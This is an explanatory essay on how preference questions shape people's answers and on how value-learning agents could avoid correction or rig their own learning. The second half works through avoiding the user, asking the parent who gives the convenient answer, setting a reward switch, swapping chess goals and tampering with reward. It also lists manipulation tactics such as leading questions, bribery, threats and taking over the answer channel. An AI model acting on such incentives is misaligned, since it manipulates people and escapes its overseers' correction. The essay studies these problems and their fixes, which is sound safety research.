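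Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people whose true preferences never changed and still reproduced the usual findings of preference change. The simulated effect was larger for hard choices than for easy ones, a pattern researchers had taken as a sign of dissonance. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof of this problem is incorrect as stated, but the problem remains in practice because it also appears in experiments.

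Chen and Risen's remedy was to add a control group whose members rate the items twice before choosing. If the gap between the chosen and rejected items grows from the first rating to the second, the choice can't have caused it, since it hasn't happened yet. The gap did grow in this group. In their first experiment, it did not grow significantly more for people who made their choice after the first rating and before the second. After Chen and Risen made the choice more important to participants, the additional growth was marginally significant (p = 0.06).

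Another remedy is to make the choice uninformative. Tali Sharot and colleagues told people they were choosing between two holiday destinations that would flash for two milliseconds, but showed them only meaningless strings of letters. People later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had chosen, but not to destinations a computer had chosen for them.

Izuma and Murayama combined four studies with adequate controls and found that choosing had an average effect on preferences of 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. An earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies, most of which lacked such controls, estimated the effect at 0.61. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, later reviewed studies free of the artefact and also concluded that the effect is real. But *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports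 no evidence of a change in an experiment where participants had to compare the items directly. Choosing can probably change preferences a little, under some conditions.

The criticism also applies to any robot that tries to monitor its own influence. Suppose a robot asks a person to rate some options, choose between them, and then rate them again. The ratings will tend to move towards the person's choices even if being asked to choose had no influence. To measure a real effect, the robot would need a control group like Chen and Risen's.

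### Failing to notice a swapped answer

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and others asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. According to Wu, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made. Johansson and Hall call this *choice blindness*. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes the same effect with jam. It also occurs with moral attitudes, where people notice between a third and a half of the swaps.

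In some of these studies, the swap affected what people said afterwards. Wu cites one in which people's later choices between faces followed the false feedback, and another in which reversing people's answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. Chen and Risen's criticism does not explain these results. The original choice reveals a preference for the option the person really chose, so later answers should favor that option over the swapped one.

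Wu tried the method on preference labels for language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's responses, a program fits a reward function to their answers, and developers train the model to score well on that function. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of responses. For four of those pairs, Wu then showed them the response they had rejected, labelled as the one they had chosen, and asked why it was better. The workers pointed out only 9% of the 200 swaps.

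The explanations give a less dramatic picture. Language models sorted them, and a manual check followed:

| What the explanation said | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The worker said the response was not the one they chose | 9% |
| The reasons matched the response they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The reasons matched the swapped response | 21% |
| The reasons were too vague to match either | 35.5% |

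Workers clearly adopted the swapped response in about a fifth of the cases. In about a third, they seem to have remembered their own choice and may not have read the page closely. The workers made their choices before the swap, so it did not affect those labels. The 91% figure suggests that asking people to explain their answers is a poor way to check those answers, but it does not measure how many preference labels are wrong.

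In a separate experiment, Wu randomly reversed labels in a large public dataset and trained reward models on it. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses for the smaller of two models, while the larger one took about 33%. Smaller gaps are mostly what one would expect. If people prefer a response 90% of the time and 16% of the labels are reversed, the labels will favor that response 77% of the time, so the log-odds fall from 2.2 to 1.2 but the ranking stays the same.

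Reversing labels on close pairs did far more damage. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels where the two responses were hardest to tell apart, the smaller model changed its ranking of 40% of test pairs. Reversing half of all labels at random, which leaves no usable information, changed its ranking of 44%. Questions designed to halve a robot's uncertainty often present close pairs like these, and people's answers to them are probably the easiest to influence.

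### Questions and later behaviour

A question may also affect what people do afterwards. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests in which researchers asked people whether they intended or expected to do something, such as give blood. Asking had a small positive effect on the behaviour, of 0.24 standard deviations. The effect was larger for easy and socially desirable behaviour, and among students.

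Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020) found a smaller effect in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*. They included only randomised trials with health-related outcomes, and the average effect across 43 trials with about 104,000 people was 0.06. With an effect of this size, if we randomly picked one person who answered the questions and one who did not, the first would do more of the healthy behaviour about 52% of the time. They also found signs of publication bias, meaning that trials with positive results were more likely to be published.

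In the six preregistered trials, the average effect was −0.02 (confidence interval −0.07 to 0.04), compared with 0.09 in the other 37. This does not prove that the effect is zero, because the trials differed in many ways and the preregistered ones had inconsistent results. But a robot designer should not assume that a single questionnaire will noticeably change what people do. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), commenting on the review by Wood and colleagues, likewise judged the case for using such questions in public health to be limited.

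Behaviour can also change without a change in preference. A question about flossing may remind someone of something they already wanted to do. If the coffee robot asks about the laptop and the person takes the long route the next morning, the question may have drawn their attention to a risk they already cared about. The robot's inference that they are careful would then be correct, and the earlier short trips would have been misleading.

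### Inconsistent labels

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable preferences in two existing RLHF datasets. In one, PRISM, they found 683 pairs of very similar items rated by the same person. In about 20% of these pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the program offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

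The researchers classified 44 cases where someone had given clearly different ratings to the same exchange. They judged that the person had no real preference in 57% of these cases and had constructed one in 32%. Because the researchers classified only inconsistent ratings, these percentages do not show how common such answers are in the whole dataset. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of which exchanges a person could reasonably have preferences about.

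The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests are. For requests that the researchers considered equivalent in meaning, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. A small follow-up survey found that about 13% of people gave inconsistent scores to items that differed only slightly in wording.

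The more consistent half of people gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Leaving out the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is a systematic bias and not just noise. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale may explain part of the link between consistency and higher ratings. The researchers leave open whether removing the most inconsistent people would produce a better reward model.

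Fatigue or mood could cause shifts that none of these comparisons would identify. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes auditing labels for changes in the rater's state during a session. These changes could carry over into the reward model and the system trained on it.

### Training people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to bring people's answers closer to a model of how people choose, whereas most work on this problem tries to improve the model. They taught participants the rewards in a delivery game, in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its goal. The participants then compared short clips of the vehicle's movements.

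Even someone who knows the rewards exactly can judge clips in different ways. For example, in one clip the vehicle moves three squares towards the goal and scores −3. In another, it moves three squares away but picks up a coin and scores −2. Someone who judges clips by *partial return*, the total points scored within each clip, prefers the second. Someone who judges them by *regret*, meaning how far they fall short of the best possible play, prefers the first. The second clip has a regret of 5, because the vehicle has used three moves to get one coin and needs three more to get back. A robot that assumes one of these rules when the person uses the other will infer the wrong rewards.

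Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways to influence which rule people used:

| What the researchers did | Participants per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant number beside each clip | 39 to 43 | yes (p < 0.01) | yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | yes (p < 0.01) | yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught it in one game, then tested in another | 10 | yes (p < 0.01) | no |
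| Changed only the question | 9 | yes (p < 0.05) | not significant |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage people to use partial return, and which reflected "better decision-making" to encourage them to use regret. In a version of the game with random events, they asked which path people would "prefer to start with", hoping to encourage a third rule based on expected results. Instead, the answers shifted significantly towards regret. Designers therefore can't rely on intuition to predict how a change of wording will affect people's answers.

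The robot usually learned better reward functions when people's answers fitted its model more closely, but not always. People who had learned to calculate partial return followed that rule closely, yet the robot learned worse rewards from their answers than from the control group's. The researchers attribute this to the limited information that partial returns provide about rewards.

Because everyone had learned the same rewards, the study separates people's answers from the preferences behind them unusually well. The answers changed with the wording while the rewards stayed fixed. The study doesn't show whether similar wording would change people's own preferences, and it is also unclear whether the explanations that Merker and colleagues attach to queries would change them. Training people in this way also makes it harder to notice that the human model is wrong, because people's answers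 will fit the model whether or not it is right.

### What a question tells the person

A robot's questions also suggest to people what it believes. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot that knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question about height may show one path that stacks the dishes correctly and one that does not. A person who sees this will think the robot is still unsure where to stack them.

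Their robot chooses the question that maximises

I(ω; q | Q) + λ · b_H(z*),

where the first term is the information gain from before. In the second term, z* summarises what the robot has learned and how sure it is, and b_H(z*) is how strongly a person who has seen the latest questions would believe that summary. The number λ sets how much this understanding counts. The robot assumes that people expect its questions to resemble what it has learned: features it is sure about should be the same in both options, and features it is unsure about should differ.

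In an online study, 50 people watched questions chosen only to reveal the robot's knowledge, and they correctly identified what it was unsure about. Ten others then taught a real robot arm three tasks. They found questions chosen both to gain information and to reveal the robot's knowledge easier to answer and more revealing than questions chosen for information gain alone (p < 0.01 for both). They noticed no significant difference in how well the robot learned. In another study, with ten new participants, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. Participants recognised that it had not learned this when it asked the combined questions, but with the purely informative ones they were unsure what it had learned about anything.

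Habibian and colleagues measured what people thought the robot knew, but they didn't measure whether this belief affected people's answers. It might, since Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people overrode their own judgement because they thought their answers would train a system. Someone who thinks the robot has forgotten how to stack dishes may choose the path with correct stacking to teach it, even though they prefer the height in the other path. The robot would then learn the wrong height, a mistake that clearer questions could prevent.

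A robot's questions could hide its mistakes about what a person wants. As the information gain falls over a series of questions, the robot increasingly shows options that agree on every preference it has inferred with confidence. If it has confidently inferred the wrong place to stack the dishes, both options will stack them there, and the person can't correct this by choosing either.

### When a changed answer is better

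An answer can change without being distorted. A person who picks the short route may not know that it passes over a laptop. If the robot mentions the laptop and the person switches, the new answer is better evidence of what they want. A question can also help someone notice a conflict between two things they care about and think it through. A rule against influencing answers in any way would prevent a robot from giving people relevant facts.

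To separate information from distortion, the robot can give different people the same fact in different words. Suppose it tells one group nothing, and half of them choose the long route. It tells a second group that the short route leads to a spill on 1 trip in 100, and a third that 99 trips in 100 on that route end without a spill. If 70% of both informed groups choose the long route, the fact probably changed their answers. If the figures are 80% and 55%, the wording accounts for the difference of 25 percentage points, and the robot can't treat either figure as the informed preference. Each person answers only once, so that an earlier answer can't affect a later one.

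This method works less well for reflection, because there is no single fact to hold constant. Ghafouri and colleagues list signs of a genuine preference: it lasts, it survives a change of wording, it predicts what the person does and it fits their related attitudes. A robot could ask again a week later without the prompt, or let the person live with each option for a few days and then choose. But a lasting answer may not come from reflection, since the effects of swapping photographs and political answers also carried over to later responses. A person can also answer consistently but misunderstand the question, for example by always taking "better" to mean "faster" when the designer meant something else.

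Another test is to tell people how the question may have influenced them and let them answer again. Someone who switched after learning about the laptop has no reason to switch back, but someone who switched because the long route came first on the screen may well switch back. The test is imperfect because the explanation is a new influence, and a person who wants to seem consistent may defend an answer they would not otherwise have given.

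## Why would a learning agent avoid questions or choose the answers it gets?

The questions in the last section changed people's answers, but the robot asking them gained nothing from one reply over another. A robot that does its job while still learning what the job is gains more from some replies than from others. Whether it tries to avoid some replies depends on how it scores its plans.

Christiano gives an example on Arbital of a robot that has to deliver a parcel. From what it has seen of the user, the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the parcel should go to the user's home and a 40% chance that it should go to the office. It earns 1 point for delivering to the right place and 0 for the wrong one. Its usual route to the user's home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch. If the robot is heading for the wrong place, the user will say so, and the robot will understand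 and change course.

### Judging later actions by the current guess

The simplest algorithm finds the reward function that best explains the user's behaviour so far and then maximises it. Here that function is "home". If the robot passes the restaurant, there is a 60% chance that the parcel still goes home, which earns 1 point, and a 40% chance that the user redirects it to the office, which earns 0 under the "home" function. The expected reward is therefore 0.6. Avoiding the restaurant guarantees a home delivery, which earns 1 point minus the penalty for the detour, so the robot will take any detour with a penalty below 0.4.

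The robot could instead keep both reward functions and weight them by their current probabilities. A home delivery is then worth 0.6 and an office delivery 0.4. Passing the user leads to a home delivery 60% of the time and an office delivery 40% of the time, for an average of 0.52. Avoiding the user is worth 0.6 minus the penalty for the detour, so the robot still prefers a detour if the penalty is less than 0.08.

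In both versions, the robot will know that the office is right after the user says "office". But when it plans its route, it mistakenly values the later delivery using only what it knows now.

*Learning what to value* (Dewey, 2011) proposed a different rule. The agent scores each possible future using the probabilities it would assign to the reward functions by the end of that future, given everything it had observed. If the robot passes the user, it will deliver the parcel to whichever place the user wants and be certain it was right, so passing is worth 1. If it avoids the user, it will still be only 60% sure at the end.

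| How the robot scores its plans | Passing the user | Avoiding the user at cost c | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| by its best guess, "home" | 0.6 | 1 − c | avoids the user if c is below 0.4 |
| by its current 60/40 weights | 0.52 | 0.6 − c | avoids the user if c is below 0.08 |
| by what it will believe at the end | 1 | 0.6 − c | passes the user |

Under Dewey's rule, the robot would even accept a loss of up to 0.4 to reach a user who was not on its route. Christiano stresses that the rule must include future observations, because with past observations alone it is the same as the simple algorithm.

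*Value learners & wireheading* has a similar example, in which a drone delivers a sandwich to a user it considers equally likely to be at home or at work. Under its current weights, the drone expects 0.5 points whether or not it finds out where the user is. It therefore has no reason to avoid finding out, but it also won't accept even a small loss to do so. Only the third way of scoring gives the information any value.

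Dewey's rule is hard to follow exactly, because an agent would have to consider every possible future. A practical agent might look only a fixed distance ahead, and then the conflict between its present and future selves can return. *Value learners & wireheading* compares this to someone who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan that falls due just after that. Two years later, the repayment will be within their next three years, and they will start to worry about it. The present self would therefore gain by preventing the later self from looking as far ahead. An agent with a similar limit might modify itself to look one fewer step ahead after each step it takes.

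### Answers the robot can predict

Even without such shortcuts, scoring plans by future beliefs works only if the agent has the right rule for forming those beliefs. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows this with an example based on the Eddie Izzard sketch "Cake or Death". An agent is unsure whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people, and gives each a probability of 50%. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and each cake or death is worth 1 point if that is the right thing to do. The agent can first ask which is right, and the answer will settle the matter.

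An agent that judges its future actions by its current values won't ask here. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5 by its present 50/50 weights. If it asks, it is equally likely to bake a cake, worth 0.5, or cause three deaths, worth 1.5, for an average of 1. Armstrong calls this the naive version of the problem, and it is the same mistake the delivery robot made. Under Dewey's rule, the cake counts for 1 if the agent learns that cake is right, and the deaths count for 3 if it learns that death is right. Asking is then worth 2 on average, compared with 1.5 for not asking, so the agent asks.

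In the more sophisticated version, the agent has worked out from earlier evidence that the answer will be "cake". Asking is now worth 1, because the agent will bake one cake and know that this was right. If it doesn't ask, its values stay at 50/50 and three deaths are still worth 1.5, so it avoids the question even though it knows the answer. Armstrong compares this to plausible deniability. If the agent could instead make three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, so it would give up as much as 1.5 points to hear an answer it could already predict.

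An agent that updated its values the way a rational person updates factual beliefs wouldn't do this. Someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince them of something should already be convinced today. Armstrong proposes the same rule for values and calls it "conservation of expected ethics". The agent can expect to learn something, but no action it takes may change, on average, the probability it assigns to any set of values. The agent in the sophisticated version violates this rule because asking predictably raises the probability it assigns to "cake" from 50% to 100%.

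The rule isn't quite enough. Suppose the agent can produce three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is easy. It will find out before it acts, so it expects to produce three of the easy thing and score 1.5. Suppose a reliable adviser is about to tell it that whichever option is hard is the right one. After hearing this, the agent will produce one of the right thing and score 1, so it has a reason not to listen. Yet the advice leaves cake and death equally likely to be right. Armstrong therefore strengthens the rule so that it also holds once the agent has learned any fact, such as which option is easy. He acknowledges that the stronger rule may be too strict to be useful, and that he doesn't know how to build an agent that follows it.

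Armstrong and colleagues later trained agents that behave in these ways. Their agent is a child in a small grid who can become a banker, for 10 points, or a doctor, for 1. The child loses 0.1 points each turn, and the first parent it asks decides which career counts. If it asks neither, each career counts for half its points. When both parents would say "doctor", the trained agent asked neither and went straight to becoming a banker. It scored 4.9 by its own measure and −0.1 by the parents' standard. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother to get the higher-scoring answer, then walked back. It scored 9.5, whereas an agent that already counted the mother's predictable answer as known scored 9.9.

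### Pushing the result and settling it early

The child chose which of two honest parents to ask. A robot can also interfere with the answer. In an example from *Rigged reward learning*, a household robot can tidy or cook, and a person uses a switch to tell it which is right. Cooking earns more reward, so if the robot can reach the switch or manipulate the person's choice, it will get the switch set to "cook".

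The robot can also gain without favouring cooking. Suppose the person will arrive in an hour and is equally likely to choose either task. The robot can flip a coin now and set the switch to match. It then knows which task to do and can start an hour earlier. Each task is still selected half the time on average, but the selection no longer depends on what the person wants.

Suppose the robot works for eight hours. Cooking earns 10 points an hour if it is the right task, tidying earns 6 points an hour if it is the right task, and the wrong task earns nothing. A robot that waits for the person can spend the first hour cooking, which earns 5 points on average, and then earn an average of 8 points an hour for the remaining seven hours.

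| What the robot does | Chance that the switch ends on "cook" | Expected score by the robot's measure | Expected score by what the person would have chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| waits for the person | 50% | 61 | 61 |
| flips a coin now | 50% | 64 | 32 |
| sets the switch to "cook" | 100% | 80 | 40 |

Setting the switch to "cook" is *rigging*, because it pushes the expected result in one direction. Flipping the coin is *influence* without rigging. In this example, the coin is even worse for the person than always cooking. The robot matches the person's wishes half the time either way, but with the coin some of those matches are for the less valuable task. A designer who checked only that the robot chose "cook" and "tidy" equally often would miss the problem.

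The robot has the same motive for flipping the coin as it ordinarily has for asking a question. If it thinks each task is equally likely to be the right one, it can earn 5 points an hour on average, and if it knows which is right, it can earn 8. The extra 3 points make it worth asking the person, but if the robot treats the result of a coin flip as the right answer, flipping the coin gives it the same increase sooner. If it could earn 8 points an hour whichever task was right, it would no longer care which way the switch went, but it would still gain by settling the matter early. This motive disappears only if the robot can earn just as much without knowing the answer.

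In Armstrong and colleagues' grid, when the parents' answers were independent and each was equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor", the agent asked the father because he was nearer. It scored 5.2 by its own measure, but only 2.45 if the mother's answer was the correct one, as the researchers stipulated.

Few real robots will have a switch, but a robot that learns by asking questions has many other ways to affect the result. Armstrong lists some of them in his 2015 paper. The agent could choose whom to ask, wait until someone was tired, or use ambiguous words or leading questions. If it generalised from people's answers to simple cases, it could choose the cases that would generalise in its favour. For instance, people often approve of pulling a lever to divert a train so that it kills one person, but not of pushing someone in front of the train, although the two cases are formally similar.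 An agent could ask about whichever one suited it. In more extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten someone, or take over the channel through which it receives the answers.

*Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing a proposed design by asking whether the agent could raise its expected score by pressing a magic button that rewrites people's minds. If it could, the design has a problem, even if the agent's only task is to pick out pictures of the number nine. An agent that scores itself by the corrections people will give it later fails this test, because it could make people approve of everything it does. The test only checks for a motive to manipulate people, so an agent that fails it may still be harmless if it is too weak to influence anyone.

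Armstrong and Leike's workshop paper *Towards Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* appeared in 2016, a year after "Cake or Death". Krakovna reports that it discusses ways to reduce the agent's incentive to manipulate the learning process. In his early posts, Armstrong called a learning process "biased" if the agent could push it in one direction. He later changed the word to "rigged" because "bias" had too many other meanings. The 2020 article by Armstrong and colleagues uses the new word and formally defines the distinction between rigging and influence.

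### Acting on the current estimate

A comment on the early post *Why we want unbiased learning processes* describes an agent that can give someone heroin or first ask whether they want to try it. The designers set the rewards so that asking always earns 2 points more than giving it without asking. If the agent gives the heroin, it will see the person's ecstasy and conclude that giving is worth 5 and asking would have been worth 7. If it asks, the person will say no, and it will conclude that giving is worth −1 and asking is worth 1. An agent that scores each action by what it will believe afterwards compares 5 for giving with 1 for asking, so it gives the heroin without asking, even though asking is better under either reward function.

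The commenter proposes that the agent choose each action using its current estimate of the reward function and update the estimate only after seeing the result. This works in the heroin example because any weighted average of the two functions puts asking 2 points ahead. The commenter says *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and others, 2017) seems to take this approach, and suggests that such an agent might be safe even if its learning process could in principle be pushed in one direction.

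Armstrong replies that the current estimate also depends on the agent's own actions. This is true, but it matters most if the agent plans several steps ahead. Such an agent can foresee how an action will change its later estimate and choose the action for that reason, which is why the delivery robot took a detour. An agent that ignores its future updates when it plans has no such motive. It may still act on an estimate that its earlier questions distorted, but it didn't ask those questions in order to distort the estimate.

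Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyse both cases in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds, but the agent's reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Stepping on the user's square corrects the function, and stepping on certain other squares also changes it. An ordinary agent that maximises whatever reward it will receive changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

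An agent that acts on its current reward function and foresees changes to it stays away from the user and the other squares, and collects rocks. An agent that acts on its current reward function but plans as if that function will never change has no reason to avoid the user. It steps on the user's square, receives the correction and collects diamonds, but only because the direct route happens to cross that square. If the user were standing two squares out of the way, the agent would have no reason to go there and would keep collecting rocks.

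The choice between these two agents depends on what worries the designer more. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent that foresees changes will protect its reward function from accidents, whereas the other will let the user change it. The designer may also make this choice unknowingly when picking a learning algorithm. Some analyses suggest that Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best available action next, tends to produce agents that ignore future changes. Some variants of SARSA, a similar method that uses the action the agent actually takes next, tend to produce agents that allow for them.

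Christiano warns that a robot that ignores future changes could also go round in circles forever. Suppose the delivery robot always follows the latest instruction, a neighbour at the user's home tells it to go to the office, and a colleague at the office tells it to go to the user's home. Each time, the robot sets off as if nobody will change its mind again. Everitt and colleagues also had to assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's behaviour. If other people can see the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

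Armstrong's own remedy in 2015 was to compensate the agent for the change. Say it is maximising u and a signal tells it to maximise v instead. After the signal, its score becomes

v − E(v | the change happens) + E(u | the change fails),

where E stands for the expected value. The second term takes away what the agent expects to earn from v, and the third gives it what it would have expected to earn from u. If the user redirects the delivery robot to the office, the robot expects 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 point, exactly what it expected from a home delivery. It therefore won't take a detour to avoid the user, and it won't go out of its way to find the user either.

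Armstrong proves that this agent fully pursues u before the change and v after it, and gains nothing by causing or preventing the change. However, it gives no weight to what it may want later. A robot that currently believes it should go home would throw away the key to the office if this saved it a moment, even if the user was about to send it there. A designer can add a reward for learning, but then the agent is no longer indifferent to the change.

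*Value learners & wireheading* suggests keeping the motive to learn and removing only the motive to interfere. The agent plans for future corrections using a world model in which its actions cannot affect what those corrections will be. The delivery robot would still seek out the user, because it expects to learn something, but would see no advantage in pressuring the user to say "home". The post concedes that this is a kind of doublethink, because the model is false. An agent that plans with this model also has no reason to guard against influencing people by accident.

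Christiano offers a different solution, in which the robot learns how people want it to behave as well as where they want parcels to go. If asked whether the robot should avoid them to escape correction, users would obviously say no. The robot could learn this and treat it as an instruction. Christiano finds this approach less principled than Dewey's but easier to use with limited memory and approximate reasoning. He considers both workable and doesn't see the problem as a serious obstacle to building AI systems that learn what people value.

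His solution works well for the detour because the user's answer is easy to predict. It is less clear what a robot should do when people have no settled view about the process, such as whether it may mention the laptop before it asks which route they prefer. The robot would have to ask them, and how it asked could affect their answers.

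## What makes a learning process open to steering, in formal terms?

The parcel, switch and cake examples each needed a separate calculation to show whether the agent had a reason to interfere. A designer would rather have a test that works for any learning method, including ones nobody has built yet. Armstrong and colleagues provide one in their 2020 article, where they define two properties of a learning method and prove what can go wrong when it lacks them.

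Such a test should catch, for example, the forum bot described in a 2018 post, *Rigging is a form of wireheading*. (Wireheading is when an agent interferes with its own source of reward.) The bot earns reward for admitting users who have the right to see the forum's secret pages, and it checks this right by asking for a password. It can earn more by giving people the password while pretending to ask for it.

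### What counts as learning

In the article, the agent acts and receives an observation on each of a fixed number of turns. A *complete history* h lists everything the agent did and saw from the first turn to the last, and a reward function R gives each complete history a number. An *environment* μ describes how the world responds by giving the probability of each observation after any sequence of actions and observations. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior ξ, which gives each possible environment a probability.

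A *learning process* ρ is a rule that gives P(R | h, ρ), the probability that R is the correct reward function, for every complete history h. This definition is broad enough to include rules that don't require the agent to discover anything, such as "Maximise whatever you have written on this sheet of paper."

*Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's 2020 post introducing the article, shows how easily such a rule can be mistaken for ordinary inference. Someone flips a coin and leaves it on a rock, where the agent can reach it in an hour. The agent assigns heads and tails a probability of 50% each, and will take the side it last sees as the answer. It can turn the coin over before its last look, even though the process looks like a prior followed by an update.

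An agent with policy π has the expected score

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) · Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R(h).

This is the general form of Dewey's rule, and it applies the final probabilities even to actions the agent took before it asked. *Reward function learning*, a 2018 post by Armstrong, describes an odd result in which a robot cooks two pizzas and then goes to a lever to set its own task to "cook". The trip produces nothing and serves only to justify the cooking the robot has already done.

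It helps to average the reward functions themselves:

e_ρ(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R.

If a history leaves two reward functions equally likely, the *expected reward function* is their average. The agent's score depends on the learning process ρ only through these averages, so two learning processes with the same averages lead to the same behaviour.

An observer can't always tell from behaviour whether a learning process is sound. A child who asks one parent to get the answer "banker" behaves just like a child who earns points for asking that parent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore judge the learning process rather than the agent's behaviour.

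### Two parents and one question

The simplest version of the career example has a single turn. The child asks either the mother or the father and accepts the answer as final. The child then maximises R_B, worth 10 points, if the answer is "banker", or R_D, worth 1 point, if it is "doctor".

The four environments are BB, BD, DB and DD, where the first letter is the mother's answer and the second is the father's. The learning process is the same throughout, but whether the child can steer it depends on which environments the child considers possible.

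| What the child believes | "Banker" if it asks the mother | "Banker" if it asks the father | Expected score, mother | Expected score, father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | 5.5 | 5.5 | uninfluenceable |
| The answers are independent, and all four cases are equally likely | 50% | 50% | 5.5 | 5.5 | unriggable but influenceable |
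| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | 10 | 1 | riggable |

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone settles the correct reward function and the history matters only as evidence about the environment. Formally, there must be a rule η that gives each reward function a probability in each environment, such that for every complete history

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ).

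When the parents agree, η makes R_B correct in BB and R_D correct in DD. The child finds out which of these two worlds it lives in by asking either parent. A Bayesian assistant that treats the person's reward function as a fixed fact is meant to learn this way.

*Unriggable* is a weaker condition, which concerns only averages. From any point in the history, written h_m, the expected result

Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) · e_ρ(h)

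must be the same for every policy π. If it isn't, the process is *riggable*. For the child, the condition means that both parents are equally likely to say "banker". BB counts equally towards both, so this holds exactly when BD and DB have the same probability, as Armstrong notes in a 2021 post, *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*.

Independent answers pass this test, but the child is still not learning a fact about the world, because in BD the career depends on which parent the child asks. No suitable η exists. After the mother says "banker", the child is certain of R_B, although the environment could be BB or BD, so η would have to give R_B probability 1 in BD. After the father says "doctor", the child is certain of R_D, although the environment could be DD or BD, so η would also have to give R_D probability 1 in BD, which is impossible because the probabilities must sum to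 1.

When the child knows that the parents disagree, it has nothing left to learn. It picks a reward function by picking a parent, and it picks the parent whose reward function is worth 10.

### Chess with the goals swapped

The robot that set its own switch by flipping a coin caused harm without rigging anything. In a chess example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent with an unriggable learning process reverses its goal. A coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its reward function gives it 1 point if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap which reward function goes with which side, so that it earns the point when its opponent wins.

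The swap doesn't change the averages. The agent has a 50% chance of ending up with the reward function that favours white either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one. If the agent played to win against an equally strong opponent, it would win about half its games and average 0.5 points. If it swaps the functions and deliberately loses every game, it can average close to 1. It then does the exact opposite of what the designer wanted, even though no reward function has become more likely.

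Rohin Shah (2020) gives a more everyday example in the Alignment Newsletter. A student could persuade her teacher to set early deadlines for the easy projects and late deadlines for the hard ones, without changing how many deadlines are early or late.

The difference resembles the statistical distinction between a treatment's average effect and its effect on each individual. Ryan Carey suggests this comparison in a comment on a post by Armstrong (2020), *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*. A drug that helps half the patients and harms the other half equally has an average effect of zero. Similarly, unriggability would require that the agent's choices have no average effect on the reward function, and uninfluenceability that they have no effect in any individual case. In the chess example, the swap changes the reward function in every game, but the changes cancel out on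 average.

### How the two properties are related

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The proof replaces P(R | h, ρ) with its definition in terms of η and then averages over the histories that a policy might produce:

Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) · P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(μ | h_m, ξ) · P(R | η, μ).

The policy π does not appear on the right-hand side. The step from left to right applies the principle behind Armstrong's "conservation of expected ethics" to the agent's beliefs about its environment.

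If the learning process is unriggable, the agent has a well-defined expected reward function at every moment, not only at the end. According to *Reward function learning*, the agent can therefore use Q-learning, which values actions one at a time, and has no reason to justify its past actions. An agent with a riggable process has to look at the whole episode to value any single action.

The converse holds only in a limited sense. For any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable process that has the same expected reward function after every history, along with a new prior that predicts the same observations. Agents using the two processes have the same optimal behaviour. But the construction may need a larger set of environments, including some that are impossible.

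The method tracks how each answer would change the expected reward function. Before the child hears any answer, this function is ½R_B + ½R_D. Hearing "banker" from either parent changes it to R_B, a shift of ½R_B − ½R_D, and hearing "doctor" causes the opposite shift. The method then assigns each environment the starting function plus the shifts that *both* parents' answers would cause, including the answer the child will never hear.

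| Environment | Reward function in the new process | Points for the child |
|---|---|---|
| BB | 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D | 14.5 |
| BD or DB | 0.5R_B + 0.5R_D | 5.5 |
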